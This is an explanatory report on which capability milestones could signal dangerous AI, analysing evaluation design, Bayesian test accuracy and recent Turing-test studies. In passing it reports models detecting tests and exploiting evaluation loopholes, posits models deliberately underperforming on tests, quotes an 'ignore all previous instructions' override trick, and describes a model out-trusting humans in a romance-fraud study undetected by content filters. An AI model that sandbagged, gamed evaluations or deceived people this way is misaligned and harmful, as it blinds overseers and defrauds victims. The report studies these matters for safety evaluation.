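# Choosing capability milestones that indicate dangerous AI

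## What a capability milestone is and what makes one useful

A capability milestone is a specified, checkable ability of an AI system that people use as evidence about a larger question. For example, many people once took good chess play by a computer as evidence about whether machines could think. In this report, the larger question is which abilities would mean that a model could contribute to a disaster. AI companies, regulators and outside researchers give different answers. Some look to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Others prefer abilities tied to a specific weapon or attack, a score on one general scale, signs that AI is taking over AI research, or damage already visible in the world.

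A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score becomes a milestone only when somebody picks a particular score and states what reaching it would be evidence of. An *evaluation* is any organised test of an AI system. The term covers benchmarks, sessions in which experts probe a model by hand, and trials in which some volunteers attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. Definitions differ on whether to include studies of people using a system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of a system's effects in real use, which usually treat its assistance as an intervention on human subjects. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts trials with human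 participants among the stronger evaluations.

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to a particular harm, and it connects the test to the danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example. A decision maker must choose whether to allow an AI system's release, and worries that software developers at a critical infrastructure site, such as a power plant, might use it to attack their employer. These insiders can already program and know the site, so a system that helps with either adds little, and a general programming benchmark would measure a skill they already have. They would find it harder to move from one computer on the network to more important ones without setting off an alarm. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to write malicious code that spreads from inside the network and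 that standard security products would probably miss.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The word "dangerous" doesn't distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do or what happens once people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or taking gambles. The review's glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

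Capabilities and propensities even behave differently as quantities. More capability never hurts performance, so psychologists who design tests for people commonly write the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot work for propensities, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. They multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success peaks in a band between a lower and an upper limit. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5.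 A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both get it wrong even if both can do the multiplication. In experiments on six families of language models, tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either did alone.

One good reason to base milestones on capabilities rather than tendencies is that outsiders can change a model's tendencies. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a determined user can often get round the refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. For this reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep versions of their models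 with fewer refusals purely for testing. This reasoning holds for misuse, where a human supplies the intent, but it is weaker for harm that a model might start by itself. For such harm, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is surely right that judging its likelihood also means assessing the system's propensity to use its capabilities.

A capability milestone can describe a model correctly and still leave the size of the risk open, because risk also depends on other facts, such as how the model is deployed. The same model poses one level of risk behind a monitored website and another when anybody can download it and remove its refusals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow ability can have large consequences if it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right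 workflow. Conversely, a model may be able to explain every step of a hazardous process to a user who has no access to the materials. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's voluntary code for AI developers has them examine a model's propensities and its "affordances", such as how much human oversight it operates under, as sources of risk separate from its capabilities.

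### Three jobs for a milestone

The oldest use of milestones is to forecast AI progress. Over roughly the past two decades, researchers have asked experts when AI would reach milestones ranging from passing the Turing test or third grade to "high-level machine intelligence", which one well-known survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) review this work in *Artificial Canaries* and find it limited because the questions are often ambiguous, the experts disagree widely, and few of them have any training in forecasting.

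High-level machine intelligence is a reasonable milestone to forecast, because surveyors can give new experts the same definition every few years and track how their predicted dates change. It would be nearly useless as a signal to add safeguards, because a machine that outperforms every worker at every task would have gained the ability to help with weapons or break into computer systems earlier, perhaps by years.

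The second job of a milestone is to trigger safeguards, and milestones used this way are called tripwires. A developer names a capability in advance, tests new models for it, and adds protections when a model has it or comes too close. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A precautionary tripwire should trigger in that situation, whatever the true level of danger. But the event can't be used to date the capability, because it marks only when testers could no longer rule the capability out. Models may have gained it earlier, later, or not at all.

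Milestones can also settle disagreements about risk better than dates can. Cremer and Whittlestone note that a spread of forecast dates does not show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers directly what they expected to see, or what evidence would considerably change their view, on whether AI will automate AI research. This was discussed in 22 of the transcripts, and coding ability came up most, eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of generated code with no errors, because then "you can rewrite most of PyTorch", a software library that much of the field depends on. Another suggested watching for an automated system that makes AI researchers ten times as productive.

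That tenfold gain would probably settle many arguments. But it would be a bad tripwire for runaway progress in AI research, because the acceleration would be well under way by the time anyone had measured it. To settle an argument, a milestone has to be one to which the two sides assign different probabilities. If optimists and pessimists both expect an achievement next year, it won't change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

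### Few false alarms, few misses, enough warning

A false alarm occurs when a model reaches the milestone but the danger is absent. A miss occurs when the danger is present but the model has not reached the milestone. Gekker and colleagues observe that an evaluation that misses a critical capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences, while one that is too strict needlessly restricts useful models and may also make people less likely to trust the test when the risk is real. Developers tend to prefer false alarms to misses. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers may send too many models on for closer testing, since overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

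Lead time is the interval between reaching a milestone and the arrival of the danger it is meant to warn of. Much safety testing assumes there will be some. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that arguments for a model's safety often rely on: that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursor abilities before the dangerous ones. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a systematic way to find such precursors. Experts would list the steps towards a feared development, draw arrows from each step to the steps it makes possible, and then watch the steps that underpin many others. They call these steps "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The method assumes that abilities arrive in a sequence experts can foresee, which is plausible for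 some kinds of progress but risky to assume for others.

A cruder way to gain time is to set the threshold below the level of capability that causes worry. The online essay *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends such a safety buffer, partly to give months of warning and partly in case the testers have failed to draw out everything the model can do. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because more harmless models reach it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field still has no real-time indicators that would give early notice of rapid gains in capability, and that many of the most informative figures, such as the share of code written by AI agents, are held inside the companies.

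Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether an event has happened, and their flaws can become apparent only when someone applies them. For example, a program called Racter met the criterion "a computer writes a book that a publisher accepts" in 1984, with a volume of surreal fragments that was published largely because a book written by a program was a novelty. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about a threshold while they design it, because a dispute does far more damage once the results are in, when a company may have a product waiting. As CSET describes it, the EU code takes the same precaution by letting developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but requiring them to fix it before the release decision comes up.

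Finally, a milestone should be hard to game. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer can train a model towards a well-known test, and sometimes test questions enter the training data by accident, which inflates the score. Bengio and colleagues report that models themselves now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that a dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

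### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the two kinds of error matter. Suppose that 10% of new models can give dangerous help. "Passing" a test here means that the model succeeds at the task, so a pass is the worrying result. For a model that passes,

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(pass).

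Test A might be a broad exam in a relevant science, while Test B is closer to the dangerous task itself. Dangerous models pass each test 90% of the time. Harmless models pass Test A 60% of the time, but Test B only 5% of the time.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 90% | 60% | about 14% | about 3% |
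| Test B | 90% | 5% | about 67% | about 1% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. On Test A, 90 dangerous and 540 harmless models pass, so about 14% of the 630 that pass are dangerous. Of the 370 that fail, only 10 are dangerous, or about 3%. On Test B, the same 90 dangerous models pass but only 45 harmless ones do, so two-thirds of the models that pass are dangerous.

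A pass on Test A would therefore be almost uninformative, while a fail cuts the chance of danger by almost three quarters. Some tests are useful mainly when the model fails them. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is ten times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in eleven, about 9%. At a starting chance of 10%, a cautious developer would add them without any test, and only a fail on Test A could change that decision. Forecasters have a formula, called the value of information, for estimating in advance how useful an answer will be to them.

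Cheap tests like A can still be useful as a first filter. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence in which testers use simple comparisons with older models to rule out the weaker ones, then run costly attack simulations only on the rest. If testers give B only to the models that pass A, they run B on 630 models instead of 1,000. If the two tests also err independently, the number of harmless models wrongly flagged falls from 45 to 27. But the number of dangerous models missed rises from 10 to 19, because a dangerous model is now missed if it fails either test.

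The result also depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous to begin with. If that share were only 1%, a model that passed the much better Test B would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous, roughly the same as a model that passed Test A in the original example.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that 90% of dangerous models pass. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter section from an AI safety textbook, stresses that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A fail is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely fail, which requires testers who bring out a model's full ability and a model that does not hold back. Suppose that some dangerous models underperform on purpose, so that only half of the dangerous models pass Test A, while harmless models still pass 60% of the time. Now 50 dangerous and 360 harmless models fail,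 so a model that fails has about a 12% chance of being dangerous, higher than the 10% chance before the test.

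## The case for the Turing test as a milestone, and the results so far

The Turing test is the best-known *imitation test*, meaning a test that a machine passes when people mistake it for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He opened the paper with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with a parlour game. The answer to the original question would depend on how people use the words "machine" and "think", and he found it absurd to settle the matter by something like an opinion poll.

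### The imitation game

The game has three players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them both typed questions, then decides which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He wanted this to replace the original question, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

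The players communicate by typing, so a machine isn't at a disadvantage for lacking a human voice or body. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of two five-digit numbers. The respondent declines to write the sonnet and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gives a sum that is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later considers the objection that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, and replies that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

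Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many people have since treated that figure as the pass mark, although the paper's own standard is the comparison with the man and the woman. Turing was more cautious in a 1952 radio discussion, where he estimated that success would take "at least 100 years" (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2026).

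### Why a pass looked like strong evidence

Turing wrote that questions and answers suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and the judge in the imitation game can choose any of them without warning. The judge can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared this to a viva voce, the oral examination that reveals whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. His imaginary examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. A program that relied on memorised answers would soon fail under such questioning.

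*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) contrasts the flexible, adversarial questioning of the Turing test with benchmarks that are mostly narrow and static, where a high score may reflect memorisation. Memorised answers are of little use when a judge makes up new questions.

Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking but fail the test because it thinks too differently from us. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine did pass. He accepted that the test might fail some machines that think, in return for rarely passing one that doesn't. That tradeoff is reasonable for a milestone of general ability, provided that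 the judges use their freedom to ask hard questions.

### How forecasters adopted the test

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil did much to make the test a forecasting milestone. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his expectation that computers would pass it by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor disagreed, and the two bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002).

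*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, which demand far more than a five-minute chat. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life histories, but the humans may not use machines to enhance their intelligence. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the human candidates.

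But three judges is a small panel. If a program has a 30% chance of fooling each judge, and the judges err independently, it will fool two or more of them about 22% of the time. A full session has at least three such trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If one were enough, this program would meet the first requirement in about half of all sessions. The ranking requirement makes a lucky pass less likely. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member can also still settle the details the rules leave open.

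Other forecasters also made the test longer or harder. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of artificial general intelligence as the moment when somebody develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. In an "adversarial" test, the judges genuinely try to expose the machine. *AGI When?*, the market behind the countdown clock on the prediction site Manifold's AI page, also depends on a "high quality, adversarial" test and refers to the Kurzweil and Kapor rules.

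The forecasting website Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, has two long-running questions that require an AI to pass a Turing test. Anthony (2020) posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a pass equivalent to winning the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. The contest reserved that medal for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game, and no program ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the question's four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Barnett (2020) posed the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its wording, reproduced in Manifold's mirror of the question, calls for a system that can "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which the participants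 can send images and audio files as well as text.

Both questions are still open, and their estimates have moved in opposite directions. The Metaculus estimate for the harder question moved earlier, from October 2033 to 15 April 2030, in the year to December 2026. The estimate for the easier one moved later, from October 2027 in October 2025 to 23 June 2028 in June 2026, the latest figure available. The later estimate probably reflects doubts among some forecasters that anyone will stage a test that counts, now that the Loebner Prize has ended. Metaculus resolved a related question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous". *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), also on Metaculus, concerns a third kind of test and had an estimate of May 2029 in October 2025.

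### Five and fifteen minutes in the United States

Jones and Bergen first released their results in 2025 and published them, with an additional experiment, in 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. Participants played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. The final data cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

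The researchers mainly tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts with seven models.

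They also entered ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist by matching key words in the user's message to stock replies. It served as a check on the interrogators, because those who could not tell ELIZA from a human were probably guessing or not paying attention. The win rate below is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

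| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

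The 15-minute column comes from the additional experiment, with 205 new online workers and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it.

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human more often than the actual humans were. Strictly speaking, this means it was distinguishable from them, since anyone who knew about the bias could beat chance by always choosing the witness that seemed less human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, and that the interrogator is comparing each witness with a mental picture of humans and of AI. ELIZA's results support this reply, since several people who chose it did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

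The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen think a pass still counts if a researcher had to tell the model how to act, because every program needs instructions and a language model with none would admit to being an AI. That seems right if the test is meant to measure the ability to imitate. But Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, accepts that the models were less able to work out for themselves what would make them seem human.

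The judges' behaviour is a bigger problem for Turing's argument. Open questioning can probe any subject, but most of these judges asked about hobbies and jobs. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges were the few who typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore all previous ones.

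### A failure in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They put 185 people from the University of Canterbury in Christchurch in separate rooms, let them practise with the chat software, and set no time limit. They also ran the man-and-woman game, which was Turing's own standard of comparison. They kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the computer game because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

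Each game had 37 trials. When a man imitated a woman, interrogators were right in 16 trials (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing. When the model GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human, they were right in 36. Games with the model lasted about 14 minutes on average, compared with about 24 minutes for games between a man and a woman.

Turing never specified the 50% pass mark that Jones and Bergen had used, but the man-and-woman result from New Zealand suggests that it is a fair substitute for his own standard.

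### A pass in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail the test in Finnish because the language makes up little of models' training text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. In May 2026, they had 36 participants play online, each acting as a judge in one game and as the human respondent in another. The machine was ChatGPT 5.2. Sessions had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

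The researchers described the experiment to the model and had it write the persona prompt itself. The prompt told the player to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one, to forget details occasionally, and to avoid lists. This partly answers Bergen's doubt, since a model did work out what would make it seem human.

At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Language misled them most. In 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only 2 of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong. In one round the judge mistook the machine for a human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb form. Judges did slightly better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models or asked about personal experience.

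This is weaker evidence than the American study. It had only 36 games, so the result is also compatible with judges whose true accuracy is about two in three. It did not include ELIZA as a check that the judges were paying attention. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it, and the researchers accept that this may have helped.

### Why the results differ

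Short time limits are probably not the main reason for the earlier passes, although Temtsin and colleagues suggest they explain them. In their data, judges were no more accurate in longer games after accounting for the type of game, and the 15-minute American games were slightly longer than their average game with the model. Time may still matter somewhat. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate with the persona fell from 65% to 56% when the limit tripled, though a drop of that size could be chance. A game's length is also a poor measure of how much the judge asked. The Finnish judges took the longest but asked an average of about five questions, while the 15-minute conversations in the United States had a median of 22 messages.

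The model and its prompt are a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo belongs to an older generation than GPT-4.5 or ChatGPT 5.2, and the New Zealand team chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their prompt asked for frequent grammatical errors but also for "formal language" in answers of up to two sentences, which is unusual in a student's chat. Jones and Bergen used the best combination from a preliminary search. The two teams differed in *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. GPT-4o, from the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, also did badly in the American study when it had no persona. In an earlier and easier version of the test, where each judge talked to a single witness, people took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

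The results also depend on the judges. The California students were better than the online workers at spotting each of the machines, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life. The New Zealand judges also shared a university with the human players, but the model's prompt only named the university and gave no facts about it. The American prompts included details such as current psychology courses. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

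Language seems to matter less than the Finnish researchers expected, but a model that passes in one community may still fail in another. They describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Which version machines have passed

Turing's 1950 forecast has come true, about 25 years late. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both fooled more than 30% of interrogators in five minutes. They did so even without a persona when the two groups of interrogators are pooled. But ELIZA reached 27% among the online workers, so 30% is a very low bar. In 2014, contest organisers used the 30% threshold to announce that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a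 long period of dubious claims.

Machines have also passed the standard three-player test, with ordinary judges and a limit of 5 or 15 minutes. Three models did so with a persona, in large samples and with a control that the judges could recognise. The New Zealand experiment used a different model and a different prompt, so its result does not overturn this. However, it means that no machine has yet passed in an experiment that also ran Turing's man-and-woman game.

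None of these experiments comes close to the two-hour adversarial test that the bet and the harder Metaculus question require. Kurzweil himself doubted that even 15 minutes would be enough, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*. The panel chosen by the two sides for the $20,000 bet would presumably know the tricks that worked best in California, and would have two hours to try them on each candidate.

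## Whether passing as human tracks danger

Some models now pass as human in short games with ordinary judges. Anyone who takes that as a sign of danger relies, usually without spelling it out, on two premises:

1. A machine can pass as human only if it has broad general ability.
2. A machine with broad general ability also has the particular abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as breaking into computer networks or planning an operation over several weeks.

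If passing as human requires certain abilities, and those abilities make a machine dangerous, then a machine that passes is probably dangerous and the test will cause few false alarms. The test could still miss dangerous machines, because a machine might have those abilities and still be easy to recognise as a machine. To serve as a tripwire, the test must also be one that dangerous machines pass, preferably some time before they become dangerous.

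### Passing without general ability

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the first premise in 1981. As an article in The Conversation explains, he pointed out that a system could pass just by looking up a stored, human-like reply to every possible input. Nobody could build this machine, since a judge who types 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can produce 10¹⁵⁰ different messages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block's example shows that passing doesn't logically require intelligence. But a milestone only needs passing and intelligence to be linked in practice, so the experiments matter more.

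The results also count against the premise that passing as human tracks danger. Instructions to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, the share of conversations in which judges took it for the human, but left its knowledge of chemistry and programming unchanged. If the win rate measured general ability, a page of acting instructions wouldn't have that effect. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the first version of the study, reproduces the instructions. The model had to play a 19-year-old who likes video games, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and keep most replies under five words. Judges noticed such details. About 27% of the reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style and 23% the flow of the conversation.

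Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. They are partly right, since a program that couldn't follow the conversation would usually lose to a person, as ELIZA did. Passing does require a model to understand what the judge means and keep its story consistent, but this is much less than general ability. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that the test relied on fluent, fitting text being scarce and a sign of the thinking behind it, and such text is now everywhere. That reliance was reasonable in 1950, when nobody knew how to produce fluent conversation without the rest of a mind.

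Some critics blame the judges when a machine passes as human. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports on a Royal Society meeting in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, where the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Her criticism is fair for contests in which each judge talks to one candidate and can just believe it. It explains less about the three-player game, where a judge who believes both candidates still has to choose between them and will be right half the time.

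### The wrong level of ability

The second premise would be a problem even with better judges, because the machine's opponents in these experiments were psychology students and online workers. A flawless pass would show only that a machine can do what such people can do in conversation, and most of them could not design a pathogen or find a new flaw in an operating system. The abilities that worry safety researchers mostly belong to specialists. Samotsvety's version of the test would partly address this by using a stronger human opponent, but nobody has run it.

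Ordinary ability can be dangerous when a developer can cheaply run thousands of copies at once. This is a concern for fraud, but it is a separate argument from the one about general ability.

### Dangerous but easy to recognise

Developers often train models to tell users that they are AI. As The Conversation's article notes, a model that does this fails the test even if it could otherwise pass, so failing is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

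To pass as human, a machine has to hide anything it does better than people. Jones and Bergen delayed each model's messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, so a 40-character reply took about 13 seconds, not counting any time for reading or thinking. In the persona prompt, they told the model that it did "not have expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. This was good advice, because judges were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it *didn't* know something. Testers looking for danger try to bring out everything a model can do, but in an imitation test they help it conceal much of that.

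Suppose a company trains a chatbot on millions of private messages. The chatbot makes typos, teases the judge and remembers that she mentioned a sister, but it can't write a working program. Another system, an agent, can find unknown flaws in software and run an intrusion for a week without help, but it answers a question about its weekend in under a second, with three paragraphs under separate headings. If the chatbot passes as human in 60% of its games and the agent in 5%, someone who uses the test to measure danger would rank the chatbot as more dangerous, put safeguards on it and release the agent.

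Changing the pass mark doesn't help. Any mark low enough to flag the agent would also flag the chatbot, and even ELIZA.

If the agent is a language model that has learnt from human writing, its developers could probably get it to pass too, by giving it the right persona prompt. Both systems would then pass, and the test would no longer separate them. Something similar has already happened in the 15-minute games, where GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 had almost the same win rate, although LLaMa-3.1 was a year older and much weaker at mathematics and programming.

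### Harder judges and other defences

Defenders of the test can fairly say they had a harder test in mind than five minutes of small talk. Over two hours, an expert judge could teach both candidates an invented card game and play it with them, or ask them to find the mistake in a program. Within minutes, the judge would identify a chatbot that relied on charm. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and rewards for correct verdicts.

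There is little evidence yet on how much expertise or extra time would help judges tell humans from machines. In one study's exit survey, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at it. Extra time did little for ordinary judges in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen had them record verdicts repeatedly during the conversation, and of 178 verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. However, neither study used experts who had prepared for the task, and it would be surprising if preparation made no difference.

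A harder test would largely fix the first premise, but it would miss dangerous systems more often, because a judge who is good at exposing machines will expose the hacking agent as well. A candidate also can't pass while showing abilities far beyond those of its human opponents, since solving a research problem in a few minutes would reveal that it is a machine.

The long test may also come too late to be a warning. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. For the imitation game, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Forecasters on Metaculus expect that in 2030 a system will meet the criteria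 that include the two-hour test. If they are right, a developer who waited for that test would be waiting more than three years after a model reached this level of mathematics.

A more inventive defence removes the human from the game. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, let any system B be both the judge and the target. B talks to an unknown partner, which is either another copy of B or a different system, A, under instructions to imitate B. Each is equally likely. A passes if

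P(B guesses correctly) ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε is a small margin over guessing. They played this game with nine language models and gave each a score, much as chess federations rate players. The resulting order was consistent with that on standard benchmarks, even though nobody had written any test questions. The models also asked more science and logic questions than human judges do.

This is good evidence that imitation can measure ability, at least when the judges probe for it and the imitator doesn't have to hide its skill. It doesn't support using passing as *human* as a measure, because the target there is a person. Mitropolsky and colleagues also prove that failure can be very weak evidence of inability. Suppose every copy of B knows a secret password and asks its partner for it. However capable A is, it fails unless it could question a copy of B beforehand. Human judges can likewise ask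 for knowledge that a capable AI may have had no chance to learn, such as which lunch places on campus are good.

I would give most weight to a narrower defence, which Jones and Bergen also make. They say the test measures "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing, and some harms depend on exactly that.

### Where imitation itself is the danger

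Romance-baiting is a fraud in which criminals befriend or court a stranger by text message for weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 5 victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had brought to compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, largely by following scripts. Managers took over only when it was time to take the victim's money. The criminals were already using language models, and most of this labour is text conversation that a model could take over.

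The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. They had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with two partners, both described as people. One was a human operator and the other was a language model set up to imitate human texting habits. Participants reported significantly more trust in the model (p = 0.007) and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations the team gave them, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

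The model had to seem human, because participants would presumably have stopped trusting it if they had realised it was a program. But seeming human can't explain the difference between the partners, because participants believed that both were human. The explanation might be the model's attentiveness, its ability to remember details, or a weak performance by the human side. The experiment didn't separate these possibilities, and with 22 participants the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also involved nothing close to the harm of someone losing their savings.

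Unlike Turing test judges, the participants had no warning that a machine might be involved. A judge knows that one of the two candidates is artificial and is trying to work out which, while a fraud victim usually isn't looking for a machine. Passing an imitation test is therefore harder than deceiving a fraud victim. Models could probably deceive unsuspecting people before any of them passed, which makes a pass a late signal even for impersonation, where the test is most relevant.

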